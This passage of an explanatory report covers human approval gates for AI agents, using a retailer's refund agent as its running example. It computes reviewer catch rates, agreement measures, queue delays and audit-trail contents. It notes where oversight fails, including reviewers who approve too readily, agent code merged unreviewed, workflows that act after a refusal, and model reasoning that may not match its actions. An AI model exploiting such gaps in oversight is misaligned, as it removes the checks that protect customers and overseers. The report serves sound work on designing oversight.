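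It does take longer. If it added three minutes to each review, using it on the 200 flagged refunds would cost another $400 a day, and it would have to stop two more wrong refunds a day to recover that. With an 80% catch rate, reviewers already stop 16.8 of the 21 wrong refunds in that group, so the catch rate would have to rise to about 90%. If they were stopping only 13.6%, there would be far more room for improvement.

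Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on agents' proposed actions, but it has some clear limits. If the courier's record is wrong, the reviewer and the agent may independently make the same mistake. For a long computer program, producing an independent answer would mean doing the whole job again. A reviewer could instead write down what the program should do with two or three difficult inputs before looking at the agent's code. People may also dislike the extra effort, and there is early evidence that they prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

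### Keeping the skill to judge

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more work a machine does, the less practice people get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the same thing will happen to people who oversee agents. Someone who used to decide refund claims and now only approves an agent's decisions may gradually forget how to investigate a difficult claim.

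So far, the evidence that people lose skills when they work with agents is mainly self-reported. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said their own coding skills were getting rusty. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* struggled to change a font size because the agent had written the code, though the cause may be unfamiliarity with the code rather than lost skill. Measuring a loss of skill would require testing the same reviewers over months, ideally alongside others who kept doing the work themselves.

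There is better evidence that reviewers' skill matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that a company should choose reviewers who know the work over those who only know the agent.

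The usual proposal for preserving skill is regular practice without AI. No trial has shown how much practice refund reviewers would need, but the retailer could give each reviewer a few ordinary refund requests a day to decide from the original records, with no proposal from the agent. These requests need a decision anyway, so the practice takes only a little extra reviewer time. New employees need it most, because they may never have decided a refund without an agent's suggestion.

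## Handling disagreement between reviewers

Two attentive reviewers can decide the same case differently. Suppose a customer says a parcel never arrived, but the courier recorded it as delivered. One reviewer approves the refund and the other refuses it. There are three likely reasons.

- One of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a message in which the courier admits delivering to the wrong address. The retailer should correct the decision, and train the reviewer if it keeps happening.
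- The rule is unclear. It tells reviewers to check the courier's record but not what to do when the record contradicts the customer. Training won't help until someone finishes the rule.
- The reviewers tolerate different amounts of risk. Both think there is a one-in-five chance that the customer is lying, but only one of them would pay out at those odds. A manager has to decide how much risk the company accepts.

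### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers make the same decision. It looks high whenever most cases have the same answer, because two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

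Suppose two reviewers each judge the 200 refunds that the retailer's risk score flags.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 170 | 10 |
| First reviewer refuses | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 of 200 refunds, or 90%. Each approves 90% of the refunds, so by chance they would both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, agreeing on 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is low because both reviewers refuse only 10 of the 30 refunds that at least one of them refuses.

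Kappa can be misleading when one answer is very common. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians checked an AI's labels for health questions. Both accepted nearly all of them, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18, because a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when there are hardly any refusals. The retailer should therefore look at the four counts as well as kappa.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the reviewers are right. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta checks the work of its business agents. It points out that agreement can fall while quality improves if reviewers who used to report almost no problems start finding more.

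### How much reviewers disagree

Turan, whose simulation of reviewer capacity appears under "Keeping reviewers attentive", also measured agreement on the same 125 coding-agent actions. A language model played three reviewers with cautious, pragmatic and strict-compliance personas, and they reached a kappa of 0.52, using a version of the measure for more than two reviewers. The figure is only a proxy for agreement between people, and the personas were designed to have different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so they disagreed on at least 42.

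People can disagree about whether an agent acted safely. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on this in 128 of 160 runs (80%). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators using safety criteria written for each case agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97%). The runs were different, so the criteria may not explain the higher agreement.

The largest set of human data comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and most cases had only two physicians.

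Experts were inconsistent before they began reviewing AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2015 study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement, falling to 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. In a 2017 study, pathologists who saw the same atypia biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some disagreement between two reviewers therefore arises because each reviewer's own judgment varies from day to day.

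Content moderators work under rules, much as refund reviewers do. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, ending in November 2022, and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. In most disputes, a person reversed a bot's decision. The logs show a dispute only when somebody acted on a case that another moderator or bot had already decided, so they can't show how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every case.

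A retailer with one reviewer per refund has the same problem. It never sees a disagreement unless it sends some refunds to two people.

### Finding the cause

Which way reviewers' disagreements go can help explain them. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had two independent clinicians judge whether 50 AI answers showed appropriate caution when a patient's message was incomplete. They agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47. One accepted 52% and the other 70%. These totals imply that the more lenient clinician accepted the answer in 11 of the 13 disagreements. Random mistakes would usually go both ways, so this pattern suggests that the clinicians applied different standards.

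Kappa would not show the difference. Suppose the second reviewer in the refund example had refused all 20 disputed refunds. That reviewer would have refused 30 in total and the first only 10, but kappa would be 0.46, almost the same as before.

In the larger medical dataset, differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The retailer should still check whether its reviewers had the courier's record before it pays for a third opinion, because supplying a missing fact may settle the case.

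Unclear wording and different tolerances for risk can produce the same disagreement in reviewers' ratings. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated AI-written health summaries. They agreed moderately on whether a summary was relevant but not at all on whether it was "justifiable". The paper attributes this to each physician's own threshold, but they may have understood the word differently. Asking reviewers to name the rule they applied and the fact that decided the case would help distinguish between these explanations.

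Some differences in tolerance are legitimate. When Yan asked 34 people to approve every action of a simulated assistant, 12 let it add $12 of unrequested travel insurance. Two of the 34 chosen at random would disagree about the insurance 47% of the time, and both could be right, because each was deciding for themselves. But a refund reviewer is spending the retailer's money, so the reviewer's own tolerance for risk shouldn't decide the case.

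### One reviewer, two or three

Suppose every reviewer catches 70% of wrong refunds and refuses 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either of two reviewers can refuse, a wrong refund gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But a correct refund now needs two approvals, so the share of correct refunds refused rises from 5% to almost 10%. If both must agree to refuse, they refuse fewer correct refunds but let more wrong ones through.

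A third option is to send cases where reviewers disagree to a senior reviewer. The rates in the table are calculated as if this person were no more accurate than the others. The last two columns apply the rates to the 200 flagged refunds, of which 21 are wrong and 179 are correct.

| Who decides | Catch rate | Wrong-rejection rate | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
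| One reviewer | 70% | 5% | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Two, and either can refuse | 91% | 9.75% | 19.1 | 17.5 |
| Two, and both must agree to refuse | 49% | 0.25% | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| Two, and a senior reviewer settles splits | 78.4% | 0.7% | 16.5 | 1.3 |

Leaving aside the price of the extra reviews, letting either reviewer refuse saves the retailer the most if a wrong refusal costs $10. If it costs more than about $33, perhaps because the customer stops buying, the senior tie-breaker saves more. Requiring both reviewers to refuse beats a single reviewer only when a wrong refusal costs more than about $104. That rule makes more sense for decisions where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval.

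The senior reviewer would see about 26 splits between reviewers a day, about nine of them over wrong refunds. That is a much higher share than among all flagged refunds, so a split is a useful warning sign.

### Shared blind spots

The 91% catch rate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose a fifth of wrong refunds look correct on the approval screen, so neither reviewer catches them, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but if either can refuse a refund, together they catch about 79% instead of 91%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches no additional errors and still refuses more good refunds.

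Kappa also rises when reviewers miss the same errors. If the two reviewers made mistakes independently, their kappa on the flagged refunds would be about 0.38. If they missed exactly the same wrong refunds, it would be about 0.59. A company that used kappa as its only measure of quality would therefore prefer the pair that catches fewer errors.

Several reviewers can agree and all make the same error. In Afrasyab's study, four AI judges from different companies all approved the same 31 answers, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of those. The clinician could also be wrong. Human reviewers with the same training and the same screen could easily share a blind spot too. In the aircraft experiments described earlier, adding a second person made no clear difference.

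A second reviewer is more useful when they check different evidence from the first. If the first reads the order page, the second could start from the courier's website. Two people looking at the plain approval prompt for the $200 refund on the jacket and shoes would probably both have approved the wrong amount.

### Blind review and adjudication

The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's answer. Otherwise the first answer will influence the second, and agreement between them may only be deference. At Meta, a person and an automated judge assess each sampled conversation separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both answers and the judge's reasoning. Experts audit a sample of these decisions.

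Luo and Gao report how accurately this process judged whether two agents had completed their tasks.

| Agent | Human alone | Automated judge alone | Both, with splits escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.9% | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The figures have no confidence intervals, so some of the improvement may be chance. The process also brought in a stronger reviewer for the hard cases, so the comparison can't separate that reviewer's effect from the benefit of two independent opinions.

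It is less clear who should settle a disagreement. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), two experts labelled agents' runs separately, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Discussion can uncover a fact that one expert missed, but the more insistent expert may also win. On Reddit, moderators who reversed another human moderator's decision had on average 51 days more experience than the person they reversed. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But they treat the last decision as the right one, so their data can't show whether senior moderators were more accurate or just had the final say.

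He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, reduced the influence of rank when settling disagreements. Their annotators chose whether an AI system should allow, warn about, review or refuse requests and answers, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases (kappa 0.755). For disputed cases, a lead adjudicator and a separate model each proposed a decision. Three people who had not been involved then voted without knowing where each proposal came from. This process is too much work for a $200 refund, but it could suit a disputed payment of $200,000.

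However a company settles disagreements, it should keep the reviewers' original decisions as well as the final one, as *AURA-Eval* (2026) did with its labels. If the final decision overwrites the originals, nobody can find out later which cases reviewers disagree on.

### Turning repeated splits into rules

Settling the same argument every week wastes the adjudicator's time. Meta's process sends each resolved disagreement to whoever can fix its cause, which may mean correcting a reviewer, revising the guidelines or improving the automated judge. If the retailer's reviewers keep disagreeing about refund claims for parcels that the courier says it delivered, the retailer could settle both the unclear rule and the question of risk by refunding a customer's first such claim and requiring an investigation for any later one.

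Written rules seem to reduce disagreement between reviewers. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts by the company's written standards and by their own opinion. Agreement (kappa) was 0.522 with the standards and 0.366 without. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) checked 37,286 Reddit moderation decisions against three versions of the same community's rules, which varied in detail. More specific rules lowered the share of ambiguous cases by 10.8 percentage points. A language model decided which cases were ambiguous, so the result may not carry over to human moderators.

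O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, also defend some vagueness in rules. Very specific rules can create loopholes, and broad ones let moderators handle situations nobody anticipated. The retailer should therefore write detailed rules for disagreements that keep recurring and leave rare ones to reviewers' judgment.

Reviewers' standards can also change while they work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this in some of the people they watched using Magentic-UI. Standards differed between people too. Three participants noticed that aquarium ticket prices varied by day, and one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. On another task, one of these three saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was probably good enough.

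Users can change their minds about their own tasks, but if a refund reviewer changes standards midweek, Friday's customers face a different rule from Monday's. The retailer could keep a short set of decided cases for reviewers to consult, and each month have reviewers decide a few old cases again without seeing the earlier decisions. If the new decisions differ, the retailer can either restore the old standard or openly adopt a new one from a stated date.

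### Fairness to the customer

In the example where one reviewer refuses ten refunds and the other refuses 30, the outcome for 20 customers depends on who opens the request. Random assignment prevents the stricter reviewer from always getting the same kind of customer, but it doesn't help the customers who happen to get that reviewer. Given enough randomly assigned cases, comparing refusal rates would show the difference between reviewers without having both review the same case.

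Letting either reviewer refuse protects the retailer's money, but it turns away honest customers almost twice as often as using one reviewer. The retailer could offset this by letting customers appeal to a different person, who would decide without seeing the first answer. Some customers will give up instead of appealing, so when a repeated split between reviewers leads to a more generous rule, the retailer should also reopen recent refusals that would have been approved under the new rule.

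Consistent decisions can still be unfair. If the retailer always believed the courier's record, every reviewer would reach the same answer and kappa would be 1. But customers in apartment buildings where couriers often leave parcels at the wrong door would lose every dispute.

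## Paying for the gate in money and time

A second reviewer catches more errors, but the extra reading costs money and customers wait longer for an answer. The $2 per review in the earlier calculations covers three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour but none of the retailer's other costs.

- Reviewers have to be on duty when a request arrives, so they spend part of the day with nothing to review.
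- New reviewers need training, and rotation means training more of them.
- If two people decide each of the 200 flagged refunds and a third settles the 26 or so splits, the extra reviews cost about $452 a day.
- The approval screen, the queue and the connection to the courier's records cost about as much for ten requests a day as for 1,000.
- Work waits behind the gate. Honest customers wait for their money, and an agent may have to stop in the middle of a job.

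Reviewers' idle time can cost more than their reading. Three reviewers on duty for eight hours cost $960 a day, but reading the flagged refunds takes only ten hours, or $400, so the other $560 pays for idle time. The table shows how this affects the gain from the gate, again leaving out wrong rejections.

| | Reading time only | Two reviewers on duty | Three reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cost | $400 | $640 | $960 |
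| Cost per review | $2.00 | $3.20 | $4.80 |
| Daily gain at an 80% catch rate | $2,960 | $2,720 | $2,400 |
| Daily gain at a 13.6% catch rate | $171 | −$69 | −$389 |
| Break-even catch rate | 9.5% | 15.2% | 22.9% |

The gate still pays for itself easily when reviewers are attentive. Reviewers who catch only 13.6% of errors appear to bring a small gain when the retailer counts only their reading time, but they lose money when it counts their whole shift. The retailer can recover some of the idle time by having reviewers answer customers' emails between refund requests, as long as they put the emails aside when a request comes in.

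Oversight can also cost more than the AI model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running an agent for a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20 to 25%. These are a consultancy's figures for one case, and the article doesn't explain how McKinsey calculated them. Variable costs exclude computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

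If the figure is right, halving token prices would cut the bank's variable costs by only 10 to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by at least 35%. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, a later McKinsey report says banks could cut costs by more than half with measures such as using cheaper models and checking only a sample of outputs. It adds that regulated work needs more caution. Sampling saves money because the other outputs go out unchecked. A random sample of refunds would also contain far fewer errors than the same number of refunds picked by the risk score.

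Oversight may also become a smaller share of the total cost of using agents if spending on tokens rises, even if reviewers cost as much as before. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that banks' spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of their total labour costs.

### How long a request waits

The retailer needs two or three reviewers, depending on how long it will let requests wait. Flagged refunds arrive at an average of 25 an hour, some close together and others after a long gap. A standard queue model assumes that arrivals and review times vary at random, and that the next free reviewer takes the oldest request. *SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents, applies this model to approval requests.

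Let *λ* be the number of requests that arrive per hour, *μ* the number that one reviewer can finish per hour, and *s* the number of reviewers. Then

mean wait = *P* / (*sμ* − *λ*),

where *P* is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. The denominator is the team's spare capacity. To find *P*, let *a* = *λ*/*μ* and *X* = (*a*ˢ/*s*!) × *s*/(*s* − *a*). Then

*P* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ˢ⁻¹/(*s* − 1)! + *X*).

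With three-minute reviews, two reviewers can finish 40 requests an hour, 15 more than arrive. *P* is 0.48, so the mean wait is 0.48/15 of an hour, or about 1.9 minutes.

| Minutes per review | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 63% | 1.9 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 42% | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 2 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 3 | 83% | 8.4 minutes |
| 6 | 4 | 63% | 1.3 minutes |

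A more detailed approval screen can double reading time, so reviews could easily take six minutes. With three reviewers, the mean wait would then be about 30 times as long. Two reviewers could finish only 20 requests an hour, so they would be about 40 requests behind by the end of the day.

Waiting times also vary widely around the mean. With two reviewers and three-minute reviews, about half of requests don't wait at all, but one in seven waits more than five minutes.

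Waits grow when review times vary more than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a related formula for a team that handles one task at a time. In it, the wait is proportional to (1 + *v*)/2, where *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The standard model has *v* = 1. Suppose 90% of the retailer's reviews took one minute and 10% took 21 minutes. The mean would still be three minutes, so a manager who tracked only average review time would see no change. But *v* would be 4, and waits would be about two and a half times as long, or nearly five minutes with two reviewers.

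Mistakes that reviewers miss also lengthen the queue if they come back to the same team as complaints or repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus the expected repair work takes less time than doing the job by hand. Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less, because every minute they spend on one case delays all the others. They did not test the model on real reviewers.

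A rush can cause delays long after it ends. If 60 flagged refunds an hour arrived for two hours, two reviewers would fall 40 behind and then need almost three hours to catch up after arrivals returned to their normal rate.

Larger teams waste less time. To review all 1,000 refunds at three minutes each, the retailer would need at least seven people. They would be busy 89% of the time, with few breaks, and refunds would wait an average of 2.8 minutes. The team would cost $2,240 a day, only $240 of it for idle time. But at an 80% catch rate, full review would gain $2,560, which is $160 less than having two people review the riskiest 200.

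### Nights and weekends

These waits apply only while reviewers are at work. If they leave at five on Friday and return at nine on Monday, a refund that the agent could have issued in seconds may wait 64 hours and then join a queue with the weekend's other requests.

Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and costs $6,720. If five flagged refunds an hour arrived overnight, each review would cost $8. If 10.5% of the refunds were wrong and the reviewer caught 80% of those, each review would save $16.80 on average, so a night shift would be better than letting the refunds through. But the retailer could save the same amount by holding the refunds until morning, for about $2 each in reading time, so the other $6 would pay only for faster decisions.

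That is probably too much for a jacket refund, but it could be worth it for an agent that repairs a company's servers, because customers might be unable to order anything until someone approves the repair.

### Delay in software work

Coding agents make the time lost to waiting easy to see because they ask for approval often and can work for hours without interruption. Vorwerck (2026) reports in the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. It produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers can review before merging. If the agent had needed permission at 10:05, it could have sat idle all night.

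The ninefold increase measures how much less often the agent stops, as expected when the software asks fewer questions. It doesn't measure how much more work gets done. For output, Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

This comparison doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. People who switch to a new mode may already be more productive, use agents more, or have work better suited to agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this problem from another company, in a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers who adopted AI tools early were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools.

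He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and accounted for general trends using coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Anthropic could do the same for auto mode or, better, assign the mode at random. Even then, a count of pull requests wouldn't show whether the extra changes were useful.

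Some enthusiastic users still keep gates for certain actions. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health told Vorwerck that they don't let the agent communicate with colleagues on its own, and an engineer at Gusto checks every action on production infrastructure by hand.

Faster agents can also move the queue to the next gate, which in software is code review. At the firm He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviews came to cover more pull requests than human reviewers did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, much as the queue theory predicts. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so quality did not visibly suffer, though these measures count only the problems that someone found.

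Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, reports larger increases. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers. Median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-use periods. Time in review can include the time developers spend revising their code, so the wait for a first review is a better measure of the queue. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that this wait roughly doubled in the same data. Merges without any review also rose by 31.3%, so some teams seem to have skipped review to avoid the queue. Because Faros compared different periods, other changes that happened as AI use grew may have contributed to these increases.

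In public GitHub projects, by contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, although merge times have lengthened for both (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026). One reason may be that many agent pull requests get no review. In the data used in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. An average that combines reviewed and unreviewed pull requests is therefore a poor measure of how long anyone waited for a reviewer.

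Unreviewed merges may be becoming less common. Agarwal and colleagues found that between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written changes. However, the reviewer was often the person who had asked the agent to write the code, so whether independent review has grown or shrunk depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

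In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes a startup where the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company tightened its approval rule. The company also changed its tests and merging procedure and worked through a backlog in the same period, so the figures can't show how much of the delay came from review.

### Ways to cut the delay

A company should first measure its own queue. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) describes a metric for the median time to a pull request's first review, which companies can compare across groups with different levels of AI use. The retailer could measure the same wait for refunds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking each reviewer's load and the age of the requests in the queue. If there is too much to review, the company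 should slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Shortening reviews greatly reduces waits when a team is close to its limit. If three reviewers cut their review time from six minutes to three, the mean wait falls from 8.4 minutes to 16 seconds. This is another reason to have the agent check the courier's record before it proposes a refund.

Software developers also favour this kind of preparation. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, who typically spent six to ten hours a week on review. One of the strategies they found most helpful was having authors and tools check the code before it reaches a reviewer. Using AI to review code was not associated with less difficulty keeping up, but the developers with the longest queues may be the most likely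 to try it, which could hide a benefit.

Approving a plan replaces many short waits with one at the start, while the user is still at the desk. This works for an overnight coding job whose result someone will review in the morning, but not for refunds.

Reviewing flagged refunds in batches takes less staff time but makes customers wait hours instead of seconds. If five customer service workers each spent two hours at the end of the day on that day's flagged refunds, the retailer would pay $400, compared with $960 for keeping three people on duty, and save $2.80 per refund. Batches are the better choice if the delay costs the retailer less than $2.80 per customer in complaints and lost goodwill.

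An agent can also do other work while a request waits. The refund agent can serve the next customer, and a coding agent can work on a part of the program that doesn't depend on the decision. The first customer still waits just as long, though. If the agent builds on a change that the reviewer later refuses, some of its work is wasted. Running several agents at once also produces more requests for the same reviewers.

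For actions that are easy to undo, review can come afterwards. Suppose the retailer sends its refunds to the bank in one file at 6 p.m. The agent could add refunds to the file straight away, and reviewers could remove the wrong ones before the file goes out. This would not delay refunds to honest customers. But the retailer would need to hold back any refunds that nobody had reviewed by 6 p.m., or accept the risk of sending them. *SARC* uses the term "reversibility window" for the time in which someone can still easily undo an action, and treats review as too slow if the wait is longer than that.

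### Letting requests expire

A deadline keeps requests from waiting forever. Cloudflare's sample code for approving expenses gives people seven days to respond. *SARC* has an example in which a purchase order of €50,000 or more counts as refused if a manager doesn't respond within ten minutes.

*SARC* requires the gate to refuse by default, because automatic approval would make it useless whenever reviewers were overloaded. At the retailer, a fraudster could then get wrong refunds approved by sending enough requests to fill the queue.

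But a short deadline can also cause many good requests to be refused. With three reviewers and six-minute reviews, about 31% of the retailer's flagged refunds would wait longer than ten minutes. The share that expired would be somewhat lower, because expired requests leave the queue and shorten the wait for others. Since 89.5% of flagged refunds are correct, most of the expired ones would be refunds the retailer owed.

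Refusal can still be the cheaper default. Approving an expired refund request unread costs an average of $21, based on a 10.5% chance of losing $200. Refusing it costs about $9 if each wrong refusal costs $10. Once a wrong refusal costs more than about $23, approval becomes cheaper on average, not counting the fraud it would encourage. Refused customers may also write again, which would add requests to the same queue. Passing the request to a second person is still better than either default, as long as the retailer tells the customer that the decision will take longer.

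### When an approval gets old

An approval needs its own time limit, because the action may run long after the decision. Suppose a reviewer approves a refund for a missing parcel at 4:55 p.m. on Friday, but the payment system is down until Monday. By then the parcel may have arrived, or the customer may have recovered the money through their bank, and the refund would be wrong even though the reviewer was right to approve it.

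When the software rechecks the facts just before paying, it should look up the courier's latest record, any claim through the customer's bank, and the total already refunded on the order. If it can't reach one of these records, it should hold the payment. A reviewer's edits need a check too, because a typing error could turn $120 into $1,200 after the software has checked the original amount. *SARC* therefore sends an edited action back through the rules before it runs.

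In software, approvals often go out of date. At the startup that Manji describes, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because someone had changed the code after the approval. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before the merge. The later changes may have been harmless, or the reviewers may have paid less attention to the second version, but the counts don't show which.

Each repeated approval adds another request to the queue, so the check should cover only facts that could change the decision. A customer's new phone number, for example, should not cancel the approval of a refund. The time limit covers changes that the software can't detect, such as a new fraud scheme that reviewers have heard about.

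## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

A check just before payment works only if the software has stored what the reviewer approved, when they approved it and which facts they saw. The retailer needs the same information if a customer disputes the decision months later. This record, called the audit trail, covers what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what the software then did.

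Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes US health insurers whose reviewers approve AI recommendations in batches while the system records only a name and a timestamp. Knight says that if someone later challenges a decision, most insurers can show that a person looked at it, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. The article gives no figures for this, and its producer, CureIS Healthcare, sells software to health plans.

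### What to record

To reconstruct a decision, the retailer needs seven things.

- The exact proposal, with the tool, every argument and the agent's stated reason.
- The evidence as the reviewer saw it. This should be a saved copy, because a link to the order page would later open the page in its current state, including any refunds made since.
- The versions of the model, its instructions, the risk score and the company's rules. Running the agent again is no substitute for saving its output, since a language model can give a different answer the second time.
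- The reviewer's identity and authority, such as the largest refund they may approve. A login that several people share can't establish either.
- The decision, the reason and any edits, with the old and new values. Jarmak points out that a reviewer might approve every one of an agent's database queries, but only after correcting it. Without the edits, the log would show a 100% approval rate for an agent that was always wrong.
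- The times at which the agent made the proposal, the reviewer opened it and decided, and the tool ran.
- The action carried out, as confirmed by the system that did it.

The audit trail should also include requests that expired or that the agent withdrew, because a trail containing only the actions that ran makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the agent's reasoning too, including plans it rejected. These logs can help engineers find where an agent went wrong, although a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the action.

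*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry for agents that pass work to other agents. It records the identities of both agents, the permissions in use and a number that links each task to the original job. If the retailer's customer service agent asked a separate payments agent to send refunds, this number would connect each refund to its approval.

### Why the decision alone is not enough

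Recording the action carried out, as well as the reviewer's decision, is useful because software can go ahead with an action the reviewer refused. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating tasks, once with an approval and once with a refusal. In four of the 59, the action went ahead after the refusal. Three of these workflows did not check the reviewer's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its path for refused requests but then set the status to "Approved".

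The researchers chose workflows with approval steps they could interpret, so the result doesn't show how common the fault is elsewhere. But all four had an approval step and would have passed an inspection that only checked whether one existed.

Software can also lose an approved action. When workflows with certain parallel or branching steps resumed after a pause, the agent-building toolkit CrewAI recorded the approvals but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It stopped all 672 refused ones. After the researchers repaired the code that resumes a workflow, all 672 approved actions ran. The runs repeated 42 tasks under different conditions, so they show that the bug exists but not how often users would encounter it. Such a bug could leave a refund listed as approved in the retailer's log while the customer was still waiting for the money.

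The models caused fewer problems than the software around them. In a separate test, three models left seven of 300 approved requests unfinished, in several cases because they asked for confirmation again. They carried out none of the 300 refused actions.

Deng and colleagues locate a fault by comparing the decision with each later step. If the reviewer approved a refund but the agent never issued the call, the model probably misread the approval or lost track of it. If the agent issued the call but the tool never ran, the surrounding software lost the call. If the tool ran after the reviewer refused, the software failed to enforce the refusal. An engineer can make this comparison only if the audit trail stores each step separately.

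### A record of one overridden refund

The jacket refund from "Showing reviewers what they need to judge an action" could leave this record. The customer had paid $200 and had already received $80 for the shoes when they asked for a refund on the missing parcel.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 4127, Friday |
| Proposal | Refund $200 to the card used for the order |
| Agent's stated reason | Customer reports that the parcel never arrived |
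| Reason for review | Risk score above the cutoff |
| Versions | Agent 8.2, instructions 31, risk score 5, refund rules 12 |
| Evidence shown | Payment of $200, Monday's refund of $80, customer's message, warning that the courier's system did not respond |
| Evidence added by the reviewer | Saved copy of the courier's web page, showing the parcel lost at a depot |
| Reviewer | Employee 27, may approve refunds up to $500 |
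| Workload | Three requests waiting, two reviewers on duty |
| Decision | Approved with a change from $200 to $120 |
| Reviewer's reason | $80 already refunded on this order; courier confirms the loss |
| Times | Proposed 10:42:00, opened 10:43:50, decided 10:46:50 |
| Check before payment | No new refund on the order, no claim through the customer's bank |
| Action carried out | Payment provider confirmed a $120 refund at 10:46:53 |

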